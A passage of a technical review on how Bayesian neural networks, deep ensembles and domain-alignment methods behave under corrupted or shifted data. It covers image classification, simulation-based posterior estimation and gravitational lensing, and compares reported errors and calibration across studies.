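The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Noise that makes the two pixels differ by 1 then adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.71 to the neuron's weighted sum. Convolutional networks use the same filter everywhere, so one constant pixel doesn't cause this problem, but a linear relation that holds in every small patch of the training images does. Independent noise breaks such relations, whereas rotations and shifts mostly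 preserve them.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that the Bayesian networks did well on clean, rotated and shifted digits but often badly on noisy ones. On digits altered by simulated fog or extra brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. In an earlier test they cite, a larger Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on the most strongly pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

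Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because each member is a conventionally trained network whose unused weights are near zero. Cruder approximations such as dropout avoid it for similar reasons. A closer approximation to exact Bayesian inference can therefore be less robust.

To fix this, Izmailov and colleagues use a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions in which the training images hardly vary. If the standard deviation in those directions were 0.01 instead of 1, the random contribution in the example would shrink from 5 to 0.05. With this prior, the Bayesian networks became more accurate on most corruptions and competitive with ensembles, but on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast they still did worse than networks with regular training.

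The experiments used small networks and omitted data augmentation, which is hard to combine with exact Bayesian inference. Adding independent noise to the training images would break the exact linear relations and so might remove much of the problem. Networks trained on noiseless simulations are probably most at risk, because the corners of a simulated galaxy image can be perfectly dark, unlike real sky.

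### Confidence on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues ran an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates on images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The table gives the calibration error for the median case and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the cases exceed. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's class scores by a constant chosen on clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
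|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less reliable as the corruption grew stronger. Ensembles were the most reliable on the harder cases and also the most accurate, so they correct some predictions as well as flagging others as uncertain. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so an ensemble's larger size doesn't explain its advantage. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well under strong corruption, because the right scaling constant depends on the data.

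Later work has confirmed that ensembles help but has also found large errors under strong corruption. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% on clean images to 57.5% at the strongest corruption, and its calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.206. If that error was all overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence on the corrupted images was about 78%. BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing most weights between members, was only slightly better calibrated than a single network because its members almost always made the same predictions.

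Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than large ordinary ensembles on unfamiliar data but worse on familiar data. In a comparison of approximation methods, *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) found that Flipout, a variational method, barely responded when the inputs became more uncertain, while ensembles responded most.

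*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites studies for and against the claim that ensembles improve calibration. These studies disagree partly because averaging lowers confidence, which corrects overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) still describes the benefit of approximate Bayesian averaging under shift as unsettled.

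### Four kinds of training on the same faults

None of these methods uses unlabelled target data. Elsemüller and colleagues compared plain posterior estimation with noise-augmented training and two kinds of alignment on the same tasks. Their study is one of the few that compare defences directly.

In the main task, the network had to recover a sharp image from a blurred one. The researchers shrank 50,000 MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels, and a simulated camera added photon noise and a Gaussian blur 1.4 pixels wide. The parameters θ were the 256 pixel values of the original image. The researchers then changed the test data in four ways:

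- More blur: the blur was 25% wider.
- Pixel noise: a random 10% of the pixels turned black or white.
- Lost rows: two of the 16 rows turned black.
- Wrong prior: the digits came from USPS, a collection of postal digits with narrower margins, and the camera stayed the same.

Noise-augmented training added random noise to the simulated observations, usually tiny or moderate but occasionally very large. The two alignment methods, domain-adversarial training (DANN) and MMD, instead used 1,000 unlabelled images from the altered test data. The table gives the typical distance between the network's sampled images and the true one, as a fraction of the range of pixel values.

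| Change | Plain | Noise-augmented | Best DANN | Best MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blur | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| Pixel noise | 0.326 | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| Lost rows | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Wrong prior | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.342 | 0.312 |

Sampling from the prior without using the observation would give an error of about 0.324. Plain posterior estimation was therefore no better than guessing when 10% of the pixels were noisy or two rows were missing.

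Noise-augmented training did best on pixel noise, which resembled the noise used in training, and also helped with lost rows. It did slightly worse than plain training when tested on the wider blur. Alignment did best on the wider blur and the lost rows. A network trained on many blur widths might have matched alignment, but the study didn't test one.

The alignment results are somewhat optimistic. For each case, the table reports the best of three alignment strengths, chosen using the true images. The aligned networks had also already trained on the test observations, without labels.

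The defences also differed in their error on unaltered images. Plain training had an error of about 0.077, and noise-augmented training about 0.178. DANN ranged from 0.08 at the weakest alignment to 0.29 at the strongest. In the blur and wrong-prior tests, MMD at its weakest setting had an error of only 0.064 on unaltered images. This low error may not be due to alignment, because the MMD networks used larger batches and saw each training image four times as often.

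### Why a wrong prior reverses the benefit

Elsemüller and colleagues explain the last row of the table by a change in what the network estimates. Plain training targets the posterior for the observed data, whereas alignment moves the network towards the posterior for an adjusted version of those data, without the parts that conflict with the simulator. Ignoring those parts is appropriate if the conflict comes from unmodelled noise, but if it comes from a wrong prior, they are the evidence that could have outweighed that prior. For example, a network trained on digits with empty edges treats ink near the edge of a USPS digit as an error.

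The mechanism is easy to calculate in their simpler experiment, where the network estimates the centre of a cloud of 100 points. The points have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and the prior for each coordinate of the centre is a standard normal distribution. Suppose the real centres lie around 3 instead of 0. For a cloud centred at 3, the exact posterior has a mean of 3 × 100/101 = 2.97, so the prior has almost no effect. Alignment makes the summaries of the real clouds look like those of the simulated ones, which moves the estimates back towards 0. This is the continuous version of the error that alignment causes when class proportions differ.

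Now suppose the prior is right, but a fifth of the points are contamination, split equally between 1.5 and −1.5. A cloud centred at 1 then has an average of about 0.8. The exact posterior is centred at 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true centre is about two standard deviations away. Across many clouds, the averages vary 20% less than in the simulations. Matching the two distributions stretches the averages back out, which can correct the estimates because the true centres have the same distribution in both domains.

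In the experiment, both alignment methods handled contamination much better than plain or noise-augmented training, and better than the exact posterior. Both did especially badly when the prior was wrong. When the clouds were wider than in the simulations, MMD lowered the error slightly but was poorly calibrated, while DANN failed to align the domains and did badly. This failure was not apparent from DANN's results on simulated data.

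### Collapse and two checks without labels

Strong alignment can make the estimates collapse to the prior, as earlier work had found. In the test with more blur, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased MMD's error from 0.134 to 0.323. With λ = 1, its error was about 0.324 in all three tests with a faulty camera, although the measured distance between the domains was zero. DANN did not collapse at any of the three values of λ. Larger batches and a smaller λ made MMD more stable.

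Elsemüller and colleagues propose two checks that don't require the true parameters. Both are measured relative to a plain network. The first measures whether alignment has reduced the distance between the simulated and real summaries. The second draws parameters from the estimated posterior, runs the simulator with them, and measures how far the results are from the real observation. The table compares plain training with the best DANN.

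| Change | Distance between summaries | Distance after re-simulation | Error in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blur | 0.089 → 0.020 | 0.019 → 0.015 | 0.169 → 0.109 |
| Pixel noise | 0.374 → 0.013 | 0.090 → 0.034 | 0.326 → 0.207 |
| Lost rows | 0.457 → 0.014 | 0.090 → 0.028 | 0.326 → 0.173 |
| Wrong prior | 0.249 → 0.019 | 0.081 → 0.150 | 0.252 → 0.342 |

Every case passed the first check, including the harmful one. The wrong prior failed the second check, as it should have. The second check would also have worked well for choosing the alignment strength λ. Picking the λ with the smallest re-simulation distance gives the same errors as in the earlier table, except that one rises from 0.109 to 0.110.

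However, the second check may be less reliable on real data. The collapsed MMD networks had the same re-simulation distance, 0.085, on unaltered images and on images with noisy pixels or lost rows. Comparing the results with the damaged images should have given larger distances, so the researchers seem to have compared them with undamaged images, which a user wouldn't have.

The later version of the study in *AI for Cognitive Science* (Elsemüller, 2025) addresses this by reporting the distances to the observed data and to clean data separately. The two distances gave similar results in a new test on a model of animal populations with some corrupted observations. In that test, noise-augmented training and alignment improved calibration but generally did not reduce the error of the estimates. Stronger alignment improved calibration further but made the estimates less accurate and less informative.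 A move towards the prior would have this effect, since a correct prior is well calibrated but contains no information from the observation.

### Uncertainty and alignment in gravitational lensing

Two earlier studies combined alignment with uncertainty estimates for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or a ring. Their main target was the Einstein radius, the angular size of that ring, which depends on the mass of the lens. Both studies trained on nearly noiseless simulated images and tested on images with simulated Dark Energy Survey noise. The lenses had the same range of properties in both sets of images, which favours alignment.

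In *Domain-Adaptive Neural Posterior Estimation for Strong Gravitational Lens Analysis*, Swierc, Tamargo-Arizmendi and colleagues (2024) added an MMD loss to neural posterior estimation and used 200,000 training images from each domain. The network was badly overconfident on noisy images without this loss and well calibrated with it.

The paper reports that alignment made the estimates 10 to 100 times more accurate, but this is based on the average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. The spread of the errors shrank less. It fell from about 0.19 to 0.08 arcseconds for the position of the background galaxy, and roughly tenfold for the shape of the lens. The paper also gives conflicting values for the unaligned network's average error in the Einstein radius, 0.26 arcseconds in the text and −0.05 in the results table.

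Agarwal, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *Neural Network Prediction of Strong Lensing Systems with Domain Adaptation*, used a simpler network that outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the Einstein radius. Its loss is a variant of

$$\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2.$$

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted uncertainty, and the second penalises predicting a large uncertainty everywhere. The table gives the medians of five training runs, in arcseconds.

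| Training | Average error, clean | Average error, noisy | Stated uncertainty, clean | Stated uncertainty, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.0164 | 0.0585 | 0.0203 | 0.0205 |
| Aligned | 0.0389 | 0.0461 | 0.0628 | 0.0628 |

Agarwal and colleagues write that alignment roughly doubled accuracy on noisy images. In the run they highlight, the average error did fall from 0.082 to 0.043, but the median error fell by only 21%. On clean images, the median error more than doubled.

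The regular network's predicted uncertainty hardly changed when noise made its errors much larger, so it gave no warning. The aligned network's uncertainty was more realistic on noisy images, but it was the same on clean ones. This follows from alignment, because if the latent vectors of clean and noisy images have the same distribution, so does anything the network computes from them, including its uncertainty.

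An aligned network therefore can't assign higher average uncertainty to noisy images, so its uncertainty can be right for both domains only if its errors are equally large in both. The same applies to classifiers. The aligned ResNet18 was 82% accurate on clean galaxies and 66% on noisy ones. Under perfect alignment, its average confidence would be the same for both, so that confidence would differ from its accuracy by at least eight points on one of them. Alignment can still improve calibration on the target, as it did for the noisy digits in *SIDDA*, but it makes the network's uncertainty less useful for detecting that the data have changed.

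A separate, unaligned network could provide that warning. *BayesFlow 2* includes a test of whether the summaries of real data are typical of the simulated ones, but alignment trains a network to remove the differences this test detects.

Neither lensing study trained a network on labelled noisy images, although the researchers had simulated the noise themselves. These studies therefore also lack a comparison with augmentation.

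### Using unlabelled data without aligning them

Some newer methods use unlabelled observations to improve the probabilistic model. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior of a Bayesian network depend on the new inputs, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. This preserves the warning that a prediction may be wrong, which alignment removes, but it doesn't recover the correct prediction.

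O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, use unlabelled observations to learn an explicit model of the difference between simulation and reality, along with the posterior. Researchers can inspect that model, whereas training with an alignment loss produces no description of what it corrected.

Mishra et al. (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, use a consequence of Bayes' rule. For any parameter value θ,

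$$p(x) = \frac{p(x|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta|x)}.$$

In p(x) = p(θ)p(x|θ)/p(θ|x), the left side doesn't depend on θ, so the right side must be the same for every θ. If it varies when the network's estimate replaces p(θ|x), the estimate is wrong. Training can therefore reduce this variation on real observations whose true parameters are unknown, as long as the researchers can calculate or approximate p(x|θ). In their first experiments, the estimates remained accurate even for data far from both the simulations and the unlabelled observations.

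This method is meant to recover the exact posterior of the assumed model, so its strengths are roughly the opposite of alignment's. For the cloud centred at 3, it would estimate 2.97, which is nearly correct despite the wrong prior. For the contaminated cloud centred at 1, it would estimate 0.79, because the assumed model doesn't include the contamination.
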